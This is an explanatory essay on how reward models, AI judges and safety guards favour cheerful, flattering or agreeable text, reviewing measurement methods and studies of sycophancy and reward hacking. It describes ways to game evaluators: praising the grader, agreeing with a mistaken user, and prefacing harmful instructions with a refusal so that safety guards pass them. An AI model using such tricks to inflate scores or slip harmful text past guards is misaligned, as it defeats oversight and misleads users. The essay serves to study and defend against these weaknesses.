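# Positive and flattering text as a shared weakness of reward models, AI judges and safety guards

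## Learned evaluators and how a bias for pleasant text is measured

A learned evaluator is a trained model that scores, ranks or classifies text. Companies that build language models rely on learned evaluators because people can read only a small fraction of what those models write. Reward models supply the reward when a developer trains a model, AI judges grade answers when researchers compare models, and safety guards screen messages in a running product. An evaluator's score is useful only to the extent that it tracks what it is meant to measure, such as the quality of an answer or the harmlessness of a message.

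Researchers have documented evaluators that favour long answers over short ones, and bulleted lists over prose, even when the content is no better. Pleasant wording may also raise scores, although cheerfulness, compliments and agreement with the reader's opinion don't make an answer more accurate or less dangerous. We need to know which evaluator and which kind of pleasantness an experiment tested before we can say whether such wording raises scores from every kind of evaluator and, if so, whether there is one cause or several.

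### The three kinds of evaluator

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score. It is usually trained on preference pairs, in which a person or an AI model has marked the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers then use the reward model's scores to train another model, called the policy, to write responses that score well. Reward hacking occurs when the scores rise but the quality of the responses does not.

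Reward models commonly tie their numbers to the labels through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the reward for response A, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. During training, the developer adjusts the model until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices the labellers made. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 0.5 gives 1/(1 + 0.607), or about 62%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%.

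Only the gap between two answers' rewards matters, so a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. A half-point gap also means different things in different models. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, measured the average gap between the better and the worse answer in human-labelled pairs. It was 9.15 for the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and 1.44 for another, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2. A compliment that adds half a point would therefore rarely reorder two answers under the Skywork model but could do so fairly often under the other.

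A judge is a language model prompted or fine-tuned to grade answers. It receives the question, one or more answers and grading instructions, and outputs a score, a choice or a written verdict. Fine-tuned judges such as JudgeLM-7B are trained on examples of grading. A prompted judge is often an ordinary chat model with no special training for grading, so its biases as a grader presumably come from its chat training, which may well include training against a reward model.

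Zhou and colleagues count reward models as "discriminative judges", while *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) calls both reward models and judges "preference models". The distinction between the two is still useful, because a reward model scores each response separately, whereas a judge is often given both responses and can compare them line by line.

A guard is a classifier that labels prompts or responses in a deployed system as safe or unsafe. In the prevailing design, according to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), the guard checks a prompt, sometimes with its response, against a list of hazards and returns a verdict. Llama Guard set this pattern in 2023. The guard in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) classifies the prompt alone, before a model answers it. The one in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical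 Report* (2025) uses three labels: safe, controversial and unsafe.

Guards learn from safety labels instead of preferences, and these labels can come from people or models. The guard in *GLiGuard* (2026) learned from safe/unsafe annotations made by people. The Qwen Team assembled 1.19 million samples, some with human annotations, and labelled the rest by taking votes among several Qwen models. The labelling doesn't involve judging which text reads better. For a guard, a favourable score means the label "safe", so a bias for pleasant wording would show up as harmful text that passes because it is pleasantly worded.

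Reward models, AI judges and safety guards overlap in their uses and training data. The Qwen Team also used its guard as a reward signal when training another language model, Qwen3-4B. It checked the result with a safety judge, a model that decides whether a text is harmful or which of two texts is safer. The judge was the much larger Qwen3-235B. GLiGuard's labels come from the WildGuardTrain dataset, and WildGuard data also form part of the Skywork preference collection, which according to Bharadwaj and colleagues underlies many of the best open reward models. Different kinds of evaluator can therefore pick up the same quirk from a shared dataset.

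### Kinds of pleasant text

Used loosely, "positivity" covers at least four different features. Suppose a user writes, "I'm sure you can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon." (You can't, because the Wall is far too narrow.) The invented replies below show the four features, followed by two related ones that people easily confuse with them.

| Feature | Invented reply |
|---|---|
| Positive tone | "What a lovely day to talk about the Moon! The Wall is too narrow to see from there." |
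| Praise of the user | "You have a brilliant mind. The Wall is too narrow to see from there." |
| Praise of the evaluator | "The Wall is too narrow to see from there. Whoever grades this has superb judgment." |
| Agreement with the user | "Yes, you can see the Wall from there." |
| Politeness | "Thank you for asking. The Wall is too narrow to see from there." |
| Apology | "I'm sorry, but the Wall is too narrow to see from there." |

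Positive tone is cheer that adds no information and isn't directed at anyone in particular. Flattery is praise directed at someone. The evaluator may be reading praise of the user or praise of itself, and the latter is an attempt to influence the grade. Agreement is the core of sycophancy, which means siding with or deferring to the user whether or not the user is right. It is also the only feature in the table that changed the answer. Five of the replies state the same fact, while the one that agrees with the user states a falsehood. An experimenter can therefore add praise to a correct answer and leave it correct, but adding agreement with a mistaken user on a factual question makes the answer worse.

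Praise is distinct from agreement, since a model can praise someone while telling them they are wrong. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) define praise as a positive evaluation of the user's attributes, performance or products, so "I understand why you feel that way" counts as comfort, not praise. In the four language models they tested, most praise concerned what the user had produced ("a strong, nuanced answer") and relatively little concerned the person, so the "brilliant mind" example in the table is of the rarer and cruder kind. They also treat excess as relative to the user, since congratulations for adding 5 and 5 may suit a child but sound absurd to a mathematics professor.

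An earlier paper, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025), tested for the same split inside models. The researchers built arithmetic and factual exchanges in which they varied separately whether the user's claim was true and whether the reply contained praise. A reply such as "You are brilliant. I think 18-12 = 5" both praises the user and agrees with a false claim. For each behaviour, they computed a direction in the model's internal activations by subtracting the average activation without the behaviour from the average with it. In Qwen3-30B, the praise direction was nearly perpendicular to the agreement directions at every layer (cosine similarity below 0.2). Adding the praise direction to the activations increased praise and left agreement almost unchanged, while adding the agreement directions increased agreement and left praise almost unchanged. This is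 good evidence about models that write text, but it doesn't settle how evaluators respond, since a reward model could reward two separate behaviours for the same reason.

Experts appear to associate a positive tone with sycophancy less than they do unwarranted praise or giving in to pushback. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Switching from a right answer to a wrong one after the user pushes back averaged 2.13, and unwarranted praise of the user averaged 1.74. Implicit behaviours that concern the user as a person, including a generally positive tone, averaged 0.14, close to neutral. Similarly, *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) started from nine candidate facets that listed excitement separately from agreement and obsequiousness.

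Measures of a bias for pleasant text should exclude politeness and apology. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) and *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) both point out that politeness can look like sycophancy and still be desirable, so a test that counts every "thank you" as flattery will treat ordinary politeness as a fault. An apology isn't cheerful and concedes nothing about the facts. Many refusals of dangerous requests also begin with an apology, so a safety evaluator could favour "I'm sorry" for that separate reason.

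Existing tests often mix agreement, cheerfulness and flattery. The sample sycophantic answer in Bharadwaj and colleagues' paper combines all three. It begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise! It's truly amazing" and goes on to call the question insightful. Zhou and colleagues test sentiment separately, but their sycophancy category includes both agreeing with users and flattering them, and none of their 12 categories covers praise of the evaluator. A result labelled "sycophancy" may therefore belong in any of several rows of the table.

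### Matched pairs

Comparing a reward model's average scores for cheerful and gloomy responses can give a very misleading measure of bias, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, give the example of a dataset in which very negative responses also have more typos and sloppier formatting. The difference in average scores then includes the effects of typos and formatting, so sentiment can appear to have a large effect even when it has none. Collecting more such data won't help, because the features would still occur together.

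What the experimenter wants is a matched pair: two versions of a text that differ only in the feature under test. In the notation of causal inference the target is the average treatment effect,

E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

where X is a prompt, R the reward, Y(1) the response with the feature and Y(0) the same response without it. Real datasets almost never contain both versions, so experimenters ask a language model to write the missing one: make this cheerful and change nothing else.

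The rewriting model also changes things it was not asked to change. To show how much this matters, Reber and colleagues chose a feature that should not affect the reward, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these reviews, full of misspelled actors' names, got a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the spelling without being asked, and the reward rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite would therefore suggest, wrongly, that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by two points, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to an 88% preference for the rewrite.

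Reber and colleagues correct for this by rewriting the text a second time. GPT-4o rewrote the cleaned-up version so that it started with a vowel again, and the result also scored −5.6. Both rewrites contain the same accidental corrections, so the two-point effect disappears when they are compared with each other instead of with the original. As the researchers added typos to a growing share of words, the plain and single-rewrite comparisons moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite comparison stayed near it.

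On real reward models, the correction gave much smaller estimates than the plain comparison for the effect of length, but larger ones for sentiment.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives unbiased estimates under two assumptions. The rewriter's accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must add to the feature's effect without interacting with it. Both assumptions are plausible for typos, but the first seems less so for pleasant text, because a model told to make an answer warmer may well lengthen it, and one told to make it colder may shorten it. Length would then change along with warmth in both rewrites, and the subtraction would not remove its effect. Experimenters studying tone or praise therefore have to check length separately.

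The Qwen Team included both the unsafe prompt "How to make a bomb" and the harmless prompt "How to make a cake" in its training data so that the guard would not treat the word "make" as a sign of danger. Relying on that word would be a shortcut, which means using a surface feature that went with certain labels in training instead of the property the labels are meant to capture. These two prompts share most of their wording but differ in harm, whereas a matched-pair test for pleasantness changes the wording and keeps the harm or quality constant.

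### Three rates and a worked example

The simplest summary of the results is the skew rate, the share of pairs in which the evaluator prefers the version with the feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 questions per feature and the double-rewrite method. For sycophancy, the questions voiced an opinion, such as whether modern art isn't just lazy compared with classical techniques. With 100 pairs, a skew rate of 60% has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus ten points, so it is only just distinguishable from the 50% expected by chance. The rate also ignores how strongly the evaluator prefers one version. A flattering version that wins by a hundredth of a point counts as much as one that wins by five points, though the two would affect a policy in training very differently.

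People may have good reason to prefer one version, so 50% isn't necessarily the right target either. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore collected three human judgments on each pair and measured how often the evaluator disagreed with the majority, which they call the miscalibration rate. This rate can be high even when the skew rates match. If people and a reward model each pick the agreeable answer in 50 out of 100 pairs, their disagreement can range from zero, if they picked it in the same 50 pairs, to 100%, if they picked it in opposite ones.

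Zhou and colleagues took human-labelled pairs in which one answer was better, had Gemini 2.0 Flash remove a feature from the better answer and add it to the worse one, and checked whether verdicts changed. Their bias sensitivity rate is the share of originally correct judgments that become wrong after this edit. Counting only originally correct judgments is meant to separate bias from plain error, such as a judge accepting 7 as the square root of 36 regardless of the answer's tone. The same rate works for a safety guard if each pair is a harmful text with and without the feature and the correct verdict is "unsafe".

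The procedure has two weaknesses. First, it compares judgments of the original text with judgments of rewritten text, so rewriting artifacts don't cancel as they do in a double rewrite. Second, another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, removed every rewritten pair on which it no longer agreed with the human label. This filter removes pairs where the rewrite reversed which text was better, but it may also remove pairs where pleasant wording misled Gemini, which would make the remaining test too easy.

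Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs of answers and picks the better one in 80. A researcher then adds praise to the worse answer in every pair and runs the judge again. This time, 12 of the 80 correct verdicts become wrong, and 8 of the 20 wrong verdicts become correct. The bias sensitivity rate is 12/80, or 15%, but accuracy falls by only 4 points, to 76% (80 − 12 + 8).

A bias for praise should not produce the 8 verdicts that moved away from the worse answer when praise was added to it. Something else must have moved them, such as an accidental edit by the rewriter, randomness in the judge's output, or perhaps a dislike of praise in some cases. Whatever it was could also have produced some of the 12 verdicts that moved towards the worse answer. McNemar's test, which checks whether flips in two directions are more lopsided than chance would make them, gives (|12 − 8| − 1)²/(12 + 8) = 0.45, for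 a p-value of about 0.5. On this evidence, the judge might have no bias for praise.

Real results can look much like this. Zhou and colleagues pooled all the kinds of bias they tested, including length and, for judges, the order of the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, flipped from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times. Its sensitivity rate is 10.2%, but its accuracy fell by about 2 points. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B the counts were 288 and 243, and the p-value of 0.056 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The much older GPT-3.5-Turbo flipped to wrong 1,087 times and to right 118 times, and its accuracy fell by more than 21 points.

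## Three views of the weakness

Suppose a careful test finds that an evaluator prefers the pleasant version of a text. The evaluator may have a weakness for pleasant writing that other evaluators share. It may have picked up a quirk from its own training labels. Or it may be correctly predicting that people like pleasant answers. Each explanation calls for a different fix.

### One shared flaw

Reward models, judges and guards do different jobs, but most start as language models pretrained on an enormous amount of human writing. Turning one into a scorer can require few changes. Tamber and colleagues built reward models from Llama chat models by replacing the layer that outputs words with one that outputs a score, then training on preference pairs. The reward models therefore started with whatever the pretrained models had learned about good and bad writing.

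In human writing, warm words tend to appear around good things. People praise meals they enjoyed and thank doctors who helped them, so a model that learns from this writing could come to treat warmth as a sign of quality. People may do the same through the halo effect, in which a good impression of one trait carries over to an unrelated one. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) gives the halo effect as one reason for testing whether a friendly closing sentence makes an answer look safer to a judge.

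Evaluators also all depend on human approval. Reward models learn from people's choices, developers train chat models against reward models, and those chat models then work as judges or label the training data for guards. If the original raters favored positive or flattering text, every later model in this chain could inherit that preference. Ordinary quality control might not catch it. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), conditions that raters share can bias them all in the same direction, and checking whether raters agree won't remove an error they have in common.

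There is good evidence for the inheritance step. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models built on two families of language model, Llama and Gemma. In earlier work that asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based reward model scored variations of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. The researchers conclude that reward models "are not a blank slate". But the result also counts against a shared flaw, since different pretrained models passed on different biases. A defender of the shared flaw has to say that a bias toward pleasant text is common to all of them, perhaps because it is so common in human writing.

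Christian and colleagues don't make that claim, and the nearest published statement of the shared-flaw view is about other kinds of manipulation. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) discuss reward models together with retrievers and rerankers, which find and sort documents for a search query. They argue that separate groups of researchers study attacks on each kind of model, even though all the attacks work by altering a text until it outscores one that deserves to rank higher. In their view, this separation hides shared vulnerabilities, including those of models that write text, and encourages defences that fit only one attack. They recommend applying attacks and defensive training developed for one kind of model to the others.

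This is an argument for a common programme of hardening, and it lends the shared-flaw view some support. However, the attacks were misspellings, swapped words and inserted sentences, and the researchers did not test flattery or guards. They also hardened each model separately. They propose that the same methods should work on many models, which is a weaker claim than saying that hardening one model protects another.

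### Separate shortcuts

The rival explanation is that reward models and guards learn from different labels, so they should pick up different shortcuts. Praise may go with the preferred answer in a preference dataset, but in safety data the favourable label usually goes with refusals such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", which aren't cheerful. A safety evaluator could therefore have a strong bias towards text that sounds like a refusal without having any bias towards cheerful text.

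Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, state this view explicitly for guards. They trace the problem to how developers build the training data. Developers get harmless responses to dangerous prompts from safety-trained models, which mostly refuse, and harmful responses from models without safety training, which comply. In WildGuardMix, a widely used training set built along these lines, no refusal of a harmful prompt is labelled "harmful". The guard is therefore never trained on a response that refuses in its first sentence and gives the dangerous instructions in its second, so it has no examples from which to learn that such a response is harmful. Feng and colleagues predicted that inserting a refusal would get harmful text past such guards, and their tests confirmed this.

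Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant make the same case for safety judges. Suppose most of the safe answers in a human-labelled test set contain an apology. A judge that agrees with the human labels may be recognising safety or just apologies, and the agreement rate doesn't distinguish the two. The researchers conclude from their tests that judges often rely more on statistical correlations than on a concept of safety. Most of their judges favoured an added apology but one clearly disfavoured it, which also counts against a single shared taste.

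Besides the halo effect, they had a second reason to test the friendly closing sentence. Offers to help with something else often follow refusals in safety data, so a judge could learn to associate these offers with safety without responding to friendliness itself. The sentence had little effect, but a large effect would have fitted both explanations.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports a result that favours the view that the shortcuts are separate, though the paper does not argue for it. Ravuru and Srivastava searched RewardBench 2, a set of better and worse answers for testing reward models, for surface features that go with the preferred answer. The features differed from one part of the benchmark to another. Apologetic refusals stood out in the safety questions, a teacherly opening in the mathematics questions and formatted headings in the factual ones. They tested no reward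 model on this data, so the result describes only the benchmark. Elsewhere in the paper they trained two small classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, on the same dataset, and RoBERTa ignored several cues that BERT relied on. A correlation in the labels therefore doesn't show that a model trained on them has learned the shortcut.

Prompted judges are hard to explain on this view because they have no grading labels of their own. A defender can point to the judges' chat training, in which they learned to apologise when refusing. But many chat models have gone through similar training, so the separate shortcuts begin to look like a shared flaw.

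### A taste, not a flaw

The preference for pleasant text may not be an error, although both of these explanations treat it as one. A classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative will react to words like "wonderful". Ravuru and Srivastava point out that this is not a shortcut, because such words express the sentiment being classified. Similarly, if a reward model is meant to predict which answer people will like, and people like pleasant answers, then a model that scores those answers higher is accurate.

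Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explicitly take this view of agreement with the user. They write that sycophancy is "a feature of the preference distribution" and not a failure of reward modelling. They contrast reward models with automatic checks of correctness, such as running a program against tests. A check that gave higher scores for agreeing with the user would be faulty. But a reward model is trained to reflect people's preferences, so it should score agreement higher if people prefer it.

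The argument follows from the Bradley–Terry formula. Solving it for the gap between two rewards gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln[P / (1 − P)]

where P is the probability that a rater prefers A to B. Say that a user holds a false belief, answer A agrees with it and answer B corrects it. If 60% of raters choose A, a reward model that fits them perfectly must score A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. One that scored the two answers equally would be less accurate.

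Shapira and colleagues average this quantity over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer. They prove that, if the raters' choices fit the formula, the reward model gives agreement a higher average reward exactly when this average is positive. Agreement can therefore get a lower average reward even if most raters prefer it in most pairs. For example, suppose ten agreeing answers are each compared with the same correction. In nine comparisons, 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer, but the tenth agreeing answer is so bad that only 1% do. Nine gaps of 0.41 and one of −4.60 average about −0.09, so agreement gets a slightly lower reward on average, although nine of the ten agreeing answers still outscore the correction.

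The proof assumes unlimited labels and a reward model flexible enough to fit them, and neither assumption holds in practice. The proof also doesn't mean the outcome is harmless. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement to stop training from making models more sycophantic. On this view, the fault lies in choosing human approval as the target.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why raters prefer agreement to a correction. An agreeing answer may feel more supportive, or raters may share the user's false belief and so think the answer is right. If shared beliefs explain much of the preference, it should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but this is still a conjecture.

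Other work gives evidence for the taste view but makes weaker claims. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people were more likely to prefer a response when it matched the user's views, and concluded that human judgments are probably one cause of sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues hold that an ideal evaluator would favour a feature about as often as people do, which is the standard the taste view needs. But they also attribute much of what they found to shortcuts in the training data.

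Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) present the newest challenge in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. In three human preference datasets, they found only a weak preference for answers that validate the user, and it was often strongest where validation was appropriate, for example because the user was right. They also identify a source of agreement with users that doesn't depend on people preferring it. A developer may ask a judge to reward empathy or supportiveness, and the judge may turn that into grading criteria that reward giving in to the user.

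Their most interesting point, I think many readers will find, concerns what a model learns from such data.

If the users in a dataset are mostly right, raters will reward agreement for good reasons, but a model may still learn that agreement itself earns reward. The flaw would then be that the model learned to use agreement as a substitute for correctness, even though the raters' preferences were sound.

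### What each view predicts

Most of the predictions below are inferences from the arguments, since few of the researchers spell them out.

| Question | One shared flaw | Separate shortcuts | A taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does pleasant wording raise scores when the content stays fixed? | Yes, for both cheer and praise | Only if that wording went with good labels | Yes, if people like the wording too |
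| Does the effect appear in reward models, judges and guards? | Yes, in all three | It varies, and may be absent or reversed | In reward models and judges of quality, but not in guards |
| Is there a common cause? | Yes, pretraining and human approval | No, apart from shared datasets | Yes where evaluators learn from approval: the raters' taste |
| Do people share the preference? | Perhaps, but evaluators may exaggerate it | Not necessarily | Yes, about as strongly |
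| Does one repair carry over? | Yes, at least in part | No, each evaluator needs its own | No, because the target has to change |

The three views differ most in what they predict about safety guards. If there is one shared flaw, cheerfully worded bomb-making instructions should get past a guard more often than plain ones. The taste view gives no reason to expect this, because people who enjoy a cheerful answer don't usually think its tone makes it safe. The shortcut view predicts it only if cheerful wording tended to appear with the label "safe" in that guard's training data.

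Finding the effect in all three kinds of evaluator would not prove a common cause, because three datasets could each happen to favour pleasant wording. A better test would vary the pretrained model and the labels separately. If the bias comes from pretraining, evaluators built on the same model should show similar bias even when their labels differ. If it comes from shortcuts, the similarity should instead appear among evaluators trained on the same labels, even when their pretrained models differ.

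"Carrying over" can also mean two things. It can mean that developers apply the same method to each evaluator in turn, for instance by adding training examples in which the flattering answer is the worse one. That could work even if the biases are unrelated. It can also mean that a repair made in one evaluator helps another without further training on the second one's own cues, which only the shared-flaw view predicts. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, holds that simple penalties can fix surface-level sycophancy, meaning stock phrases such as "you're right that". This fits the shortcut view well. If the preference is a real human taste, though, a penalty should make a reward model worse at predicting what people choose, even if it improves the resulting answers.

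Different views can also be true of different evaluators. A reward model might reflect its raters' taste while a guard relies on a shortcut. The shortcut view is hard to refute because someone can explain almost any result afterwards by suggesting a correlation in the training data. Feng and colleagues addressed this by first examining two training sets and then testing the cue they had found there. Outsiders can't do the same for guards whose developers haven't published their training data.

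## Do reward models pay for positive and agreeable text?

Reward models, including some of the strongest open ones from 2025, often score an answer higher when it agrees with a mistaken user. The evidence that they also score a positive tone higher is weaker, and much of it comes from older or smaller models. Few experiments test praise separately from agreement and tone.

### Sentiment in a preference dataset

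*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined which features of a text a reward model had learned to reward. It used Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset of 160,800 pairs of conversations. In each pair, a person had chosen one conversation over the other for its helpfulness or harmlessness. The reward model, from the open-source project OpenAssistant, has 435 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The baseline was an earlier version that OpenAssistant had not trained on hh-rlhf.

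GPT-4 Turbo labelled each conversation for 19 features. Two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, were what the dataset was supposed to teach. The other 17, which the researchers call spoiler features, included eloquence and positive sentiment. The researchers then fitted a linear regression:

r(t) = α + β₁f₁(t) + β₂f₂(t) + … + error

Here r(t) is the reward for text t, α is a constant for each prompt, and each f is 1 if the text has a feature and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient β, called the "feature imprint", estimates how many points the feature adds to the reward when the other labelled features stay the same.

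The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier version to 2.09, on rewards that ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Revel and colleagues list sentiment fifth among the features that most affected rewards, after harmlessness, respect for privacy, helpfulness and eloquence.

This regression can't show that positive wording itself raised the reward, because it controls for the labelled features but not for others, such as factual accuracy, that might go with a positive tone. The labels are also uncertain, since some changed when a different language model did the labelling.

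The researchers' second measure, "alignment resistance", is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected text above the text people chose. It was 26%, compared with 43% for the earlier version. Training on hh-rlhf corrected the ranking in 26% of all pairs but reversed a correct ranking in another 8%.

Resistance was more likely when the rejected text had attractive features, including positive sentiment. The pleasant tone may have misled the reward model, but the human labels may also have been wrong. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice 86% of the time on pairs that both versions ranked as people had, but only 34% of the time on pairs that both versions ranked the other way. These figures appear to leave out the many pairs for which GPT-4 Turbo's labels favoured neither text. The low agreement on the second group means either that the human labels there are noisy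 or that the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo make the same mistakes.

A rewriting experiment gives more direct evidence about tone. A small language model, Mistral 7B, reworded a random 1% of the pairs, or about 1,600, with instructions to change the style and keep the meaning. The share of pairs that the reward model ranked as people had fell from 74% to 71%. Revel and colleagues then looked for changes in the labelled features that went with new errors, and only changes in sentiment had a statistically significant effect. The odds of a new error were 1.13 times as high when the chosen text became less positive, and 1.12 times as high when the rejected text became more positive. (The paper's sentence about the second figure says "chosen", but its symbol refers to the rejected text.)

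These effects are small. If 10% of pairs would have become wrong anyway, multiplying the odds by 1.13 raises that to about 11.2%. The comparison is fairly well controlled, because Mistral had reworded all the pairs, including those whose sentiment label stayed the same. But rewrites that changed the tone may also have changed other things more. The paper's summary, that rewriting entries to sound more positive increases the risk of misalignment, is too broad, because a more positive tone should cause errors when the worse text has it but could prevent them when the better text does.

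### One-word answers

Using answers too short to rewrite avoids rewriting accidents. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, each score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This is the study in which a Gemma-based model favoured "Love" and a Llama-based one "Freedom". A token is a word or a fragment of text, and the vocabularies of Llama 3 and Gemma contain about 128,000 and 256,000 tokens respectively.

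They compared the rewards with two published lists of words rated for sentiment, including AFINN-111, which rates words from −5 to 5. Rewards rose with sentiment, and in eight of the ten models they rose more steeply among positive words than among negative ones.

The question partly explains both results. "Joy" is a better answer than "massacres" to a question about the greatest thing ever, so even a perfect reward model would give positive words higher scores. Distinguishing among positive words also matters more, because some are good answers and others are only passable, while nearly all the negative words are bad answers whose order hardly matters.

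Christian and colleagues therefore tried two more questions. "What, in one word, is the best thing ever?" gave much the same pattern, with a steeper slope among positive words in nine of the ten models. When they asked for the worst thing ever, negative words earned higher rewards. The slope was steeper among negative words on average, though only five of the ten models showed this. A model that simply rewarded positive words would still have favoured "joy", so these models were responding to the question.

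The weaker reversal might mean that some preference for positive words remained, but it could have other explanations, such as word frequency. In the same data, common words tended to earn higher rewards than rare ones, even after adjusting for sentiment, and for the "worst" question this held in eight of the ten models. The researchers also suggest, but did not test, that reward models could become more sensitive to positive words because companies ask raters to choose the better response and never the worse one.

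The researchers also searched for longer answers that one of the smaller models, GRM-Gemma2-2B, scored very highly. The search program repeatedly swapped tokens to raise the score, and the results were mostly ungrammatical. One high-scoring answer about the best thing ever ended with "Cheers friend!" and another included "congratulations ENJOY". An answer about the worst thing ever ended with "This famous response WINS!"

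We would expect to find friendly filler and self-praise if the model rewarded them, but the researchers did not remove these words to see whether the reward fell. The best answers about the worst thing also scored lower than the best answers about the best thing (7.67 against 9.68). This is weak evidence about sentiment, because Bradley–Terry training only determines the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt.

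Reber and colleagues' double rewrites, which used full-length texts, are better evidence that tone affects rewards.

### Agreement with a mistaken user

The evidence about agreement is more recent and easier to interpret. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models. Three are from the series introduced in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), and one of these led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The fourth is from the research institute AllenAI. The fifth is an OpenAssistant model of the same type that Revel and colleagues studied. It is far weaker than the others, scoring 26.4% on RewardBench 2, compared with 89.4% for the best Skywork model.

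The questions came from four benchmarks covering mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. Fein and colleagues kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the correct option highest. They then added a suggestion to the user's message, such as "I think the answer is" followed by one of the options, and scored the options again. The reward model had already ranked the correct option first, so an inability to identify it can't easily explain a switch to the user's wrong option.

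| Reward model | Favoured the user's answer when it was wrong | Favoured the user's answer when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

Ideally, the middle column would be 0% and the last column 100%. The last column also gives a rough check of whether adding any sentence would have changed the ranking. The AllenAI model almost never abandoned the correct answer when the user suggested it, but switched to the user's wrong answer more than half the time, so it was evidently following the user. The OpenAssistant model abandoned the correct answer about 40% of the time even when the user supported it, so much of its 63.3% may come from the presence of an added sentence rather than a preference for agreement.

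The AllenAI model and Skywork-Llama-8B both build on Llama 3.1 8B, yet one favoured the wrong answer nearly twice as often as the other. Their pretraining was the same, so later training presumably accounts for much of the difference. This fits the view that reward models learn from their preference labels to favour agreement, though the comparison covers only two models.

The subject of the question mattered too. The AllenAI model favoured the user's wrong answer on 75.6% of the mathematics questions but only 26.5% of those from PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong answers. The figures for Skywork-Llama-8B were 51.0% and 11.7%. Perhaps a user's opinion has more influence when the reward model initially prefers the correct answer only slightly, but the experiment doesn't test this.

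Multiple-choice options are much shorter than typical chatbot answers. Shapira and colleagues tested longer answers in their work on how training amplifies sycophancy. For each factual question in which the user expressed a false belief, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. Several public reward models then scored the answers. The endorsing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user had challenged a previous answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

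These reward models therefore scored corrections higher on most prompts and don't generally prefer agreement. But training a model on many such prompts would reward false answers on about a third of them. The size of the effect is uncertain because the answers aren't matched pairs. A model that defends a falsehood may write at a different length or in a different tone from one that corrects it, and either difference could affect the reward.

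### Attempts to remove the preference for agreement

Fein and colleagues also tried to repair the reward models without retraining them. For each bias, they found a direction in the model's activations by comparing averages, as Vennemeyer and colleagues did for praise and agreement. They then removed this direction from the activations:

h′ = h − (p · h)p

Here h is the list of activations from which the model computes its reward, and p is the direction, scaled to length one. Anything that affected the reward only through p no longer affects it.

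This repair worked well for a bias against hedging. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer had lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, and the repair brought that average drop close to zero. It also reduced biases about length and, in some models, about an answer's position in a list. Together, the repairs lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

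The repair failed for agreement. On the BigBench benchmark, it cut the rate at which Skywork-Qwen-8B switched to a user's wrong answer from 36.5% to 16.0%. But when the model was originally wrong and the user was right, the rate at which it accepted the user's answer also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On mathematics, the repair made the AllenAI model switch to wrong answers more often (88.7%, up from 75.6%) and accept helpful corrections much less often (27.6%, down from 96.3%).

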